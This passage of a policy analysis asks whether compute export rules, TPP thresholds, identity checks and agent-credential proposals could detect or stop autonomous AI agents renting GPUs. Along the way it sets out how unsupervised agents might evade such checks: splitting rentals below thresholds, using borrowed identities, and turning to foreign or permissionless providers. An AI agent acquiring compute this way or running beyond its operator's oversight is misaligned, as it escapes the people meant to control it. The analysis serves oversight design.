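The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the proposed rule would cost American companies a total of between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide largely because the bureau didn't know how many companies the rule would cover. It assumed 25 providers for the low estimate and added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers for the high one, although it acknowledged that most of those resellers probably don't resell cloud computing.

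The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said a better category would be companies that provide computing infrastructure and web hosting, which numbered more than 17,000. Neither figure appears to include people who rent out a single GPU from home.

The two sides were also far apart on the cost of checking one customer. The bureau expected an employee to need 20 minutes on average, which the coalition put at about $39. The coalition compared this with a 2022 survey by Fenergo, a company that sells compliance software to banks, in which a single bank review cost between $500 and $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. For a provider with 10,000 new foreign customers a year, the checks would cost

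10,000 × $39 = $390,000

on the bureau's estimate, and between $5 million and $45 million at the banks' prices.

The bank figures are probably too high for most GPU rentals, because a cloud provider might check an individual's documents automatically. The bureau's estimate of 20 minutes may be realistic for an individual but seems too low for a company with several foreign owners.

The bureau's estimate of the government's own costs is also doubtful. It put the cost of reviewing 500 notifications at $409,200, assuming that two employees would each spend ten hours on every notification at $102.30 an hour, but those figures multiply to $1,023,000. The published total would allow each employee only four hours per notification, which is little time to judge whether a provider's checks work.

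Even a $39 check would be expensive for the smallest rentals. It costs as much as about 91 hours on a GPU at $0.43 an hour, and Vast.ai accepts deposits from $5. A provider would have to pay for the check itself, charge new foreign customers more, or turn away the smallest ones. A higher minimum deposit would keep out some agents with very little money, but also students and hobbyists with just as little.

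## Is an agent's rental large enough for compute-threshold rules to notice?

One agent's rental is far too small to trigger a compute-threshold rule. Identifying every customer is expensive, so some rules and proposals apply only to customers who use a lot of computing power. The United States adopted such a rule in November 2026, with a threshold equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. An agent running one of the largest open-weight models needs about eight GPUs. A thousand such agents would need far more than the threshold, but nobody could add up their rentals without knowing they were connected.

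### How much memory an agent needs

A model's parameters have to fit in GPU memory while it runs. The space they take up is

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each needs 70 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on one H100, which has 80. A model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each needs 500 gigabytes, so it fits on a standard server with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes between them. Many trillion-parameter models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster, but all of them still have to be in memory.

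An agent also needs memory for the text it is working on. The model stores some intermediate results for every token it has read or written, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, these take up

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

For each token, every layer stores two sets of results, each with eight groups of 128 two-byte numbers. The 10 gigabytes left over on a single H100 would hold about 30,000 tokens, or a little over 20,000 English words, and somewhat less in practice because other software needs memory too. An agent writing a long program could need more than this, and therefore a second GPU.

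### What the rental costs

The costs below use two low advertised prices. Massed Compute charges $0.43 an hour for its cheapest GPU, and Akash advertises an H100 for $1.33 an hour. The calculations assume that the Massed Compute GPU has enough memory for the smallest model.

| Model | Memory for parameters | Hardware | One copy, per day | A thousand copies, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | One small GPU | $10 | $10,320 |
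| 70 billion parameters at 8 bits | 70 GB | One H100 | $32 | $31,920 |
| 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 500 GB | Eight H100s | $255 | $255,360 |

Hyperscalers generally charge more for the same chips. But one server can answer requests from many agents at once, so a thousand agents don't need a thousand copies of the model. Sharing a server would cut the cost per agent, but shutting it down would stop every agent that relied on it.

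Most agents would run out of money long before they reached these numbers. The $50 that samiopenlife reported earning in 79 days would pay for less than five hours on eight H100s. The much richer agents in METR's scenario could rent about 8,600 H100s at Akash's price for every $100 million a year they made from fraud, if that many were available.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on November 19 even though the public can comment until January 19, 2027. It addresses a gap in the export controls on AI chips that let Chinese companies rent advanced Nvidia chips in other countries when they couldn't legally buy them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* gives the example of Megaspeed International, which built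 data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing to large Chinese technology companies.

The gap came from the bureau's own reading of the law. According to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau concluded in January 2009 that export rules didn't apply to computing capacity provided through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014. The new rule narrows that exception by attaching conditions to the chips.

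Anyone who exports advanced chips, or moves them between or within foreign countries, now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a significant amount of computing to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), such as China. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. US export law treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller can't escape the rule by not asking.

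A data centre's owner or operator may also need a licence if the centre starts selling significant computing to Chinese companies after the chips arrive, even if someone else imported them. Data centres that were already selling it have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau will decide applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shopper.

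The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. This is similar to a bank's search for beneficial owners but has a narrower purpose. The investigation should reveal a Chinese parent behind a company in Singapore, but it wouldn't establish whether anyone at that company was supervising an agent.

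"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of chip power. Morrison Foerster says the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers", which share resources, balance work between them and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the computing they sell to Chinese customers separate from the rest.

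The size of the rental doesn't matter for most agents, because the customer is not a Chinese company. An American company could rent 10,000 H100s in Malaysia for its agents without triggering this part of the rule.

### How one agent compares with the threshold

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

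1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The result is practically the same for 16-bit operations, which the chip performs half as fast. The threshold therefore corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

| Hardware for one copy | TPP | Share of the threshold | Copies needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 gaming card | about 5,300 | 0.04% | about 2,270 |
| One H100 | 15,832 | 0.13% | 758 |
| Eight H100s | 126,656 | 1.06% | 95 |

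At Akash's price, renting enough H100s to exceed the threshold costs about $24,000 a day.

Using newer chips doesn't change the result much. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and roughly 180 gigabytes of memory. Four of them would hold the trillion-parameter model comfortably, and their combined TPP would be 144,000, or 1.2 percent of the threshold.

Earlier US rules also used TPP, though for other purposes. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) sorts individual chips, with one dividing line at a TPP of 21,000, regardless of how many chips a customer rents. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced and has now formally withdrawn, did cover quantity. According to JD Supra, exporters using one of its exemptions would have had to notify the government before shipping chips with a combined TPP of 3.2 million or more, or about 202 H100s. An eight-GPU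 server would have been 4 percent of that.

Commercial limits are much tighter than any of these. Latitude.sh limits new accounts on hourly plans to $100, which would rent eight H100s for about nine and a half hours at Akash's price.

The November rule could still affect small customers indirectly, because a data centre has to know how much of its computing goes to Chinese companies to show that it is below the threshold. Lawyers describe that total somewhat differently. Morrison Foerster writes of computing provided to "companies", and Wiley of computing provided to "an entity". If all Chinese customers count together, 95 of them with one eight-GPU server each would put a data centre over the limit, so its operator would have a reason to ask even small corporate customers where they and their parent companies are based. The operator would have little reason to ask if the limit applies to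 each company separately.

Hundreds of hosts on a marketplace like Vast.ai or a permissionless network like Akash might exceed the threshold if counted together. But each host normally runs its own customers' work on its own machines, which doesn't look like the unified operation in Morrison Foerster's description of linked data centres. A spare room with a gaming card would presumably not count as a data centre.

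### A threshold designed for training

The best-known proposal for identity checks above a threshold is older than the November rule. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who were using enough computing to train a frontier model, meaning a highly capable model that could be dangerous. The proposal's main aims were to warn the government about sudden advances in AI and to close the export-control gap that the bureau addressed three years later.

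They opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers because they thought it would take business from American companies and push China to develop its own supply. They also preferred renting chips to selling them, since a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while a government can't take back a chip once it has been exported.

Customers above the threshold would face checks much like a bank's. They would have to provide proof of incorporation, the names of their directors, and the birth dates, home addresses and official identity numbers of their beneficial owners, and say in general terms what they wanted the computing for. A customer whose funding was unclear might have to explain it or lose access. An agent without an operator would struggle to answer these questions, but it would face them only if it rented an enormous amount of computing.

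Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold set at the computing used to train models such as GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached at the time. They measured computing as the total number of operations over the whole project. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they could calculate this total without looking at the customer's data. The companies would also set warning levels, for example at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and begin the checks before the customer reached it.

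Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Eight H100s performing 16-bit operations at full speed manage about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ per second, or 2.5 × 10²³ per year. An agent would have to occupy them continuously for

(2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (2.5 × 10²³) = 80 years

A thousand such agents would reach the same total in about 29 days, provided that somebody counted them as one customer.

This measure differs from the one in the November rule. TPP is a rate, so an agent's TPP stays the same however long it runs, while Egan and Heim's total grows every hour. The bureau was concerned about companies running advanced models as well as training them, and a rate covers both. Egan and Heim deliberately left running models out of their proposal, although they thought governments might want to oversee it later. The reports in the 2024 US proposal covered foreign customers' training, so they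 would also have missed an ordinary agent, which only runs a model.

Running a model takes far less computing than training it. For a model that uses all its N parameters for every token, the usual approximations are

training ≈ 6 × N × D operations
running ≈ 2 × N × T operations

where D is the number of tokens in the training data and T is the number of tokens the finished model processes. Running a model involves about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Training also requires a pass backwards through the model to work out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much work again.

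An agent uses as much computing as its model's training did once it has processed three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 45 trillion tokens, which would take more than 1,400 years at 1,000 tokens per second.

Training a large model and running agents also differ in the hardware they use. Egan and Heim point out that developers prefer to train on a large group of GPUs with fast connections between them. Few suppliers can provide this, and orders worth tens of millions of dollars normally involve a sales team, so the supplier would know about the order before training began. Agents need no connection to each other except perhaps to exchange messages, so they can rent from whichever suppliers have spare capacity.

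In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagined an AI model behaving like a computer worm and seeking more computing power, perhaps to copy itself. They wanted checks to ensure that anyone obtaining computing power was a legitimate legal entity. Their threshold would do little to achieve this, because a worm could spread widely while each rental stayed small.

Egan and Heim's suggestion to combine their scheme with Executive Order 13984 would help more. Every customer would go through a light check, and only those above the threshold would go through a thorough one. An agent renting one server would face the light check. How well that worked would depend on the same questions about identity and American customers that Commerce left open in 2024. Egan and Heim rejected a threshold low enough to include every model because it would "capture too much information to be useful" and burden the industry.

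### Stricter conditions from Nvidia's sellers

Some chip sellers have set a limit far below the government's. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes a CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that companies selling Nvidia's chips have told neoclouds they won't supply GPUs if any of the computing will go to Chinese companies. Nvidia itself had said only that it wouldn't sell to customers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms.

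The sellers' condition effectively sets a threshold of zero. To comply, a neocloud would have to know where every corporate customer was based, including one that rented a single GPU for an afternoon. The seller would need the neocloud's customer list, or other evidence about its customers, to check whether the neocloud was keeping its promise.

This could extend checks to renters much too small for the November rule. However, a neocloud could meet the condition by finding out a customer's country and parent company. Those checks would not flag a hidden operator who appeared to be American, or an agent that an honest French customer had forgotten about. A neocloud that doesn't need chips from these sellers could ignore the condition.

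The new restrictions may also make computing cheaper for everyone else. Stan reports that thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips, many of them meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, have gone up for sale since the rule took effect. Asian data centres are looking for American customers, and B300 rental prices have fallen by about 7 percent in a month. The rule was only a week old at the time, so it can't explain the whole fall. If rental prices kept falling and the fall spread to older chips, an agent that had to pay for its own computing would find it slightly easier to do so.

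### What Congress has considered

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clearer authority to control foreigners' remote use of American chips. Commerce could then regulate the rental directly instead of through conditions on the chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it still needed the Senate's approval. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

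Under the bill, Commerce would still have to decide which foreign customers to restrict and how much computing they could use. The bill would not itself create an identity check for every renter. An agent that rented computing in an American's name would fall outside a rule about foreigners, as it would under the 2024 proposal.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a different bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. According to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce. These reports wouldn't depend on a threshold, so a company could report a small rental that looked suspicious, but it would have little to report about an agent that avoided attracting attention.

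### Do many small rentals add up?

One objection to this arithmetic is that the danger may come from many agents together. A thousand copies of a trillion-parameter model would use more than ten times the computing power in the November threshold, though each would use about 1 percent of it. On this view, a government that looks at rentals one by one could miss a group of agents with as much combined computing power as a large data centre.

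The objection is correct about the total. If N copies each use hardware with a TPP of p, and they spread evenly over s unconnected suppliers, each supplier sees

N × p ÷ s

If 1,000 copies each rented eight H100s, spread evenly across 20 suppliers, the figure for each supplier would be about 6.3 million, just over half the threshold. The total would be about 127 million. Each supplier would see at most an ordinary mid-sized customer, or about 50 small ones if the copies used separate accounts.

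Banks have met the same problem. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting their transactions to stay below that amount. Congress made this a crime. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try something similar by splitting large training projects into smaller ones. Splitting makes training less efficient, because training runs best on closely connected machines. A population of agents, however, rents in small, separate amounts from the start, whether or not anyone is trying to avoid attention.

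Suppliers know which chips they have rented out and for how long, so they could easily calculate the TPP or the total number of operations. They would also need to know which accounts belong to the same renter, which is harder.

A single company can, to some extent, detect when several accounts belong to the same customer. Vast.ai already looks for people with several accounts, and Egan and Heim would make every provider responsible for doing so. Accounts that share a card, owner or source of money are the easiest to link. The company could then apply its limits to the linked accounts as a group.

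Someone would have to combine different companies' records to add up a customer's rentals across them. Egan and Heim suggested that providers exchange information, but warned that US competition law might restrict this. The companies would also need a reliable way to recognize a customer they shared, such as an official company number or a verified passport. A self-reported name and email address would not be enough. Adding up rentals this way therefore depends on the identity checks that a threshold was supposed to make unnecessary for small customers.

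Anyone can add up the leases of a single wallet address on Akash and follow payments between addresses, but this would not reliably link agents that had each earned their own money.

A rule would also have to define when two agents count as one customer. If one operator started a thousand copies, grouping them by operator is an obvious choice. If the copies have no operator, they may have nothing in common except the software they came from. Running the same model is poor evidence of a connection, because thousands of unrelated customers may have downloaded Qwen3.8 27B. There is a better case for treating two copies as one customer if they share a wallet or take instructions from each other, but a supplier usually can't see those instructions, and confidential computing would hide even more.

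Governments could avoid the problem of grouping accounts by lowering the threshold enough to cover a single agent. For the trillion-parameter model, that would mean checking everyone who rents an eight-GPU server, including many start-ups and university laboratories. For a 27-billion-parameter model, it would mean checking everyone who rents one good gaming card. A threshold that low would no longer exempt small customers, and the $39 cost of a check in the bureau's 2024 estimate would exceed the agent's first three days of rent.

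## Can an identity check tell who is behind an account run by software?

An identity check can show that a real person took part in opening an account, but not who uses it afterwards. Software for spotting forged documents and fake faces varies greatly in quality, and even perfect software would accept a real person who later hands the account to somebody else or to a program. Several proposals would tie an agent to a person more directly, but an operator who wants to hide has little reason to take part.

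### What each check establishes

A full identity check has three steps, according to the *Identity Proofing Overview* in the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency. The organisation first collects enough information to single out one real person. It then confirms that the evidence is genuine and checks the details against the issuer's records or another reliable source. Finally, it establishes that the person presenting the evidence is its rightful owner, for example by comparing their live face with the photograph.

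Most cloud sign-ups include only part of this procedure.

| Check | What a successful check establishes | What it leaves open about later use |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent to an email address or phone | The applicant could read messages sent there | Who reads those messages now |
| Card payment or small test deposit | The applicant had the card details or could see the bank account | Whether the account holder agreed, and who is spending the money |
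| Identity document | The document appears genuine, and its details are correct if the provider compared them with official records | Whether the applicant was the person named on it, and who took over later |
| Live face compared with the document | The person named on the document was probably present at sign-up | Who, or what, has logged in since |
| Company registration and owners | A company exists and has declared certain owners | Whether those are the real owners, and who runs the company's software |

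A payment check can be stronger evidence of identity than it looks. NIST accepts bank accounts as "fair" evidence, the lowest of its three grades, partly because banks have to identify their own customers. But a thief can still type in a stolen card number. For the highest grade, "superior", the issuer must have checked the person in an attended process and cryptographically signed the document's data, so the provider can verify the signature instead of judging a picture.

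Once the applicant has passed, NIST's procedure links the new account to a way of logging in. From then on, the provider normally checks only the login, so a passport check in January is no evidence of who is using the account in June.

### How often forgeries get through

The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial identity-checking products in 2025. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that the department tried seven document checkers on identity documents from Maryland and California, and on fakes obtained through a government laboratory.

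A document checker can accept a fake or reject a genuine document. Microblink, which makes the best-performing product, says the department set a 10 percent threshold for each error. Five of the seven products accepted too many fakes, and four rejected too many genuine documents.

| Product | Fakes accepted | Genuine documents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Microblink, by its own account | 0.88% | 3.15% |
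| The product that rejected the fewest genuine documents | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| The product that rejected the most genuine documents | over 10% | over 97% |

The product in the bottom row accepted less than 3 percent of genuine documents and more than 10 percent of fakes, so a fake was over three times as likely to pass.

A provider's choice of product would depend on what it is worried about. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them use fakes like those in the test. Microblink's product would let through about one fake and turn away about 312 honest applicants. The product in the middle row would let through about 14 fakes but turn away only about 59 honest applicants. A cloud company that mainly wanted to avoid unpaid bills might prefer the second product, because it would lose fewer paying customers.

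Products that match a selfie to a document did better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that 1,632 volunteers helped test 16 of them. Ten met all of the Department of Homeland Security's thresholds and five met its stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

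A match is useful only if the face belongs to someone who is really there. Liveness checks try to establish this by asking the user to do something (active checks) or by analysing the image alone (passive checks). Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of six active products and one of 12 passive ones kept successful attacks within the department's limit. One active product stopped every attack but rejected about 6 percent of genuine users, slightly more than the department allowed.

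These attacks presented something false to a camera. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* lists a fake video feed as a separate threat that needs extra defences, such as confirming that the picture came from a real sensor. The Homeland Security results therefore don't show how well the products would handle synthetic video, and the tools for making it have presumably improved since 2025.

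They also don't measure how often an invented identity gets through. NIST calls this synthetic identity fraud and gives the example of a credit card opened under a made-up name to create a credit history. A product that only examines a document's appearance can't establish whether the person exists. NIST recommends comparing the applicant's details with official records, including death records.

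### What banks and company-formation firms asked for

Identity rules for banks and company-formation firms are much older than any proposal for cloud providers, and researchers have tested how well these businesses follow them. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment in which researchers posing as business consultants emailed company-formation firms around the world to ask what forming a company would cost and which identity documents it would require. Under international standards, the firm should establish who really owns the company.

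The first round, in 2010–11, had 7,146 approaches to almost 3,800 firms. The second, in 2020–21, had about 5,400. The published shares don't add up to exactly 100 percent.

| Response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Firm required an authenticated identity document | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Firm accepted a copy without authentication | 10.2% | 9.1% |
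| Firm required no identity document | 8.7% | 10% |

Among firms that replied, 22 percent required no document in the first round and about a quarter in the second. If a share r of all approaches produces such an offer, a customer needs on average

1 ÷ r

approaches to get one. That was between 11 and 12 in the first round and 10 in the second. In the first round, customers needed more than 25 approaches in offshore financial centres but only about ten in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Few American firms answered, but 274 of the 660 that did were willing to set up a company without identification.

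A decade of stricter rules produced no visible improvement, though Findley and his co-authors call the comparison over time tentative because the two rounds drew on different lists of firms. The experiment also recorded what firms offered by email, so some might still have asked for a document before completing the sale.

Findley and his co-authors found a related weakness in public registers of company owners, which required owners to declare themselves but not to prove anything. One owner in the British register was listed as Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". A cloud company that relied on such a register to find a customer's beneficial owners would have learned only what the customer had chosen to enter.

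Banks did little better at focusing on risky customers. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes how researchers set up 12 companies with different apparent risks and approached 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms for accounts. Signs of terrorist financing led to more refusals and fewer replies, but the companies' risk otherwise made almost no difference. About a third of the replies that asked for documents did not specify that these had to identify the real owner, so any representative's papers might have been enough.

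Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) suggest in *Banking bad?* that banks may simply be following routines, since they responded no more to a customer's likely profitability than to its risk. The proposed US rule could have the same weakness, because it would also rely on each company to judge its own risks.

The rates may not carry over to cloud companies, because an employee answering an email can forget to ask for a passport, while an automated sign-up page has the same requirements for everyone. But automation would not stop a renter turned away by one company from trying another, as the fictitious consultants did.

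### A real person can pass the check for somebody else

Better forgery detection makes no difference if the document is real and the face belongs to its owner. Someone may lend or sell an identity, lose one to a thief, or take money to complete a check. NIST also lists the threat of a person giving identity documents to an attacker who poses as a possible employer. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a verified person can obtain many accounts. Workers there would pass the check and give the accounts to AI systems.

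A genuine person's chance of passing a document check and a liveness check depends on how often each wrongly rejects people:

(1 − document rejection rate) × (1 − liveness rejection rate)

With false rejection rates of 3.15 percent for Microblink and 4.8 percent for a good active liveness product, about 92 percent of real people using their own documents would pass, ignoring errors in matching the two faces. This rate is the same whether the person wants the account or is passing it on. If a vendor makes its product easier for honest customers, people who lend their identities will also pass more often.

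Nobody seems to have a good measure of how common this is. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. The estimate does not separate accounts opened by willing people from those opened by bots, or show how many were for computing.

Supporters of identity checks can reply that a borrowed identity is still much better than none. Investigators gain a witness in the person who lent it, the borrower has to pay for it, and the payments may leave a trail.

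A person who lends their identity to an operator is most valuable as a witness when the operator is hiding. The lender's name, document and face are on file, and the lender may be able to say who paid. An operator who could otherwise have rented anonymously now depends on the lender's silence. But a lender who answered an online advertisement may know only a false name, and a victim of identity theft may know nothing. NIST recommends notifying people at a confirmed address when somebody completes a check in their name, which gives victims a chance to object.

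Cost is a weak barrier to a single agent. If borrowing an identity cost $100, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would equal less than ten days' rent for the smallest agent in the earlier comparison and less than ten hours' rent for one using eight H100s. A large group of agents would find it more difficult. If every agent needs its own account, and each of s providers allows one person a accounts, then N agents need at least

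N ÷ (a × s)

people. A thousand agents with one account per person at each of 20 providers would need 50 people, any of whom could talk, demand more money or report the accounts stolen. The operator could reduce that number by running several agents in one account, up to its spending limit or quota.

The reply is therefore a convincing case for investigating agents and limiting their numbers, but it does not show that an identity check would keep one agent from renting one machine. If providers enforced limits per person, the need to borrow identities could slow the growth of the agent population in METR's scenario.

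### Proposals for tying software to a person

Researchers have proposed three main ways to connect an agent, or the account it uses, to somebody.

| Proposal | Who issues it | What a provider would verify |
|---|---|---|
| Personhood credential | A government or another trusted organisation | One real person holds the credential; no name |
| Identifier for an AI system | The company that runs the system for its users | Which running copy of the system this is, and the information attached to it |
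| Authenticated delegation | The operator, whose own identity someone else may have verified | This is an agent, whom it acts for, and what it may do |

**Personhood credentials** rely on two things Adler and colleagues say AI can't do: pass as a person in the physical world and break modern cryptography. An issuer first checks, perhaps with a passport or tax number, that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The holder keeps the credential on a device. When a website requests it, the device produces a mathematical proof that the holder has a valid credential, without revealing which one.

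Each person has a different pseudonym on each website. A cloud company could therefore limit each holder to one account and refuse to let a banned holder return, but it could not match its pseudonyms with another company's. Adler and colleagues mention that a service might want to give each person free computing credits only once. They prefer several competing issuers, to protect privacy, so one person could hold a few credentials but not hundreds.

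These credentials are a poor substitute for a passport in an investigation because of the same privacy that makes them attractive. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a victim who wants to sue an agent's operator has to know who the operator is, which the credential alone doesn't reveal. The credential also wouldn't supply the name and address that the proposed US rule would require from foreign customers.

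An identifier for an AI system would work like an aircraft's tail number. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a unique number for each "instance", roughly one conversation with an AI system. The number would come with information such as past incidents and any other instances that instance had created. That could help an investigator trace a group of agents to their common origin.

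Chan and colleagues designed their system for companies that run AI models on users' behalf. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented GPUs has no such company to issue the number. They left that case for later work, suggesting a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites automatically. Such a service would give the agent a number, but the issuer wouldn't know who was behind the agent without a separate identity check.

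A hash of the model file, a short code calculated from its contents, can't serve as an agent's ID number. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents built from the same weights have the same hash.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds a step called identity binding, which authenticates a person or company and links it to the agent. The paper compares this to the registry behind a car's licence plate. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when a court required, so the provider wouldn't have to publish it or even see it.

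**Authenticated delegation** fits computer rental best, because the operator normally has an account already. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the operator sign a digital credential that names the agent and lists what it may do. The agent presents this credential to the service, which checks the signature, the operator's identity and the permissions. An operator could, for example, allow an agent to rent one GPU and spend up to $100 a month. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, existing standards that let people sign in to one service with an account at another.

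Agents now often act as their users. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation, because the service can't distinguish the user from the agent. With delegation, the agent's access token would identify both the user and the agent. The provider would then know that software was using the account, and the operator could cancel the agent's access without closing the account.

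South and colleagues suggest that the operator's identity could be anything from an email account to a stronger digital identity. If the provider checked only an email address, the credential would reliably link the agent to that address and nothing else. A person who lent their identity could also sign the delegation.

### Would hidden operators take part?

An operator who wants to stay hidden can leave the agent unlabeled and let it use an ordinary account. Adler and colleagues admit that a website may struggle to detect this if the agent takes over after sign-up. They also argue that voluntary labels might still work, because trustworthy operators would want to prove themselves, so people would gradually become suspicious of agents without proof.

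This argument is weaker for computer rental than for a service like an online marketplace where people negotiate. For years, customers have rented machines through ordinary scripts that use access keys and carry no label, so an unlabelled agent wouldn't stand out. The provider would have to require credentials from all software, which would inconvenience many customers who use no AI.

Requiring everyone to prove they are a person would also exclude some people. Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people have no official identity document. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that reducing anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and expose people to harassment. They conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents.

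The proposals are still at an early stage. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too soon to tell whether agent identities would be effective or practical on a large scale. In February 2026, NIST asked for comments on a draft project plan, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the draft concerns agents that work inside organisations' own systems, rather than strangers renting servers.

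### When the agent outlives its operator's attention

A credential can remain valid after the operator has died or lost interest. Adler and colleagues want personhood credentials to expire, or issuers to ask holders regularly to prove themselves again, so that stolen or transferred credentials are less useful. Expiry would also limit how long an abandoned agent could use one. If a credential lasts T days and the operator disappears at a random point in that period, it remains valid for an average of

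T ÷ 2

more days. A yearly credential would leave an agent about six months, and a monthly one about 15 days, assuming that the provider cut off the agent when the credential expired. Shorter periods are more trouble for everyone else. The renewal must also require the person, because an agent that controlled its operator's device might otherwise be able to renew the credential itself.

An identifier has no such effect by itself. The number would still distinguish the agent from others, but the contact behind it might not answer. Attached certificates can also go out of date. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest that a certificate could state how independently an agent is allowed to act, and note that claims about its future behaviour may become less reliable the longer it runs. For example, a certificate issued while someone was reviewing the agent's work daily would be misleading a year after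 the reviews stopped.

When a person delegates authority to an agent, the result depends on who can cancel that permission. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a recommendation that every agent identity have an owner of record and an entry in an authoritative register. A company manager could then find a departed employee's agents and reassign them or shut them down. An individual who set up an agent at home may have no one to do this.

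Shared agents are harder to stop. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent permission remains valid. This makes sense if one of several colleagues leaves, but it could also keep an agent running after its only remaining sponsor has forgotten about it.

*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking the agent's authority each time it does something important, and issuing a single-use credential. Before approving a payment, the system would look up the organisation's current record of who may do what and count the payment against the agent's limits. This would stop an agent soon after somebody removed its permission from the record. But if the operator died and nobody updated the record, the agent could keep paying its rent.

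## Where else could an agent get computing if regulated providers refused it?

An agent refused by American cloud companies could still rent from a foreign one, since many countries have no law requiring cloud companies to verify their customers. It could also try Akash, which had 249 GPUs in June 2026, plenty for one agent but far too few for the growing population in METR's scenario. It could also get computing without a cloud company taking on a new customer, by using its operator's own machines, buying from a reseller or using machines an intruder has taken over.

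If every US cloud company verified every customer, American or foreign, for even the smallest rental, the checks would go further than the 2024 proposal. Because Vast.ai and io.net are US companies, their renters would be checked too, even if they used a host's machine abroad.

### How many GPUs would be left

On June 23, 2026, Akash had 249 GPUs from 61 hosts, and renters were using 119 of them, according to indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026), a personal blog that quotes the network's own capacity data. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, which summarizes a report by the research firm Messari, says an average of 334 GPUs were available and 84 were in use in the first quarter. In its review of 2025, Akash Network reported more than 1,000 GPUs.

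Subsidies help explain the fall. In September 2025, Akash Network's *Provider Incentive Pilot 3* listed 808 GPUs, 456 of them H100s, that the network was paying hosts to supply. Most were on contracts of about a year. As contracts neared their end, Akash Network's *PIP3.5* asked token holders to fund another year for 24 H100s, 64 H200s and 32 A100s, and warned that these GPUs would otherwise leave the network. If all 120 were online in June, nearly half of the network's GPUs depended on this subsidy.

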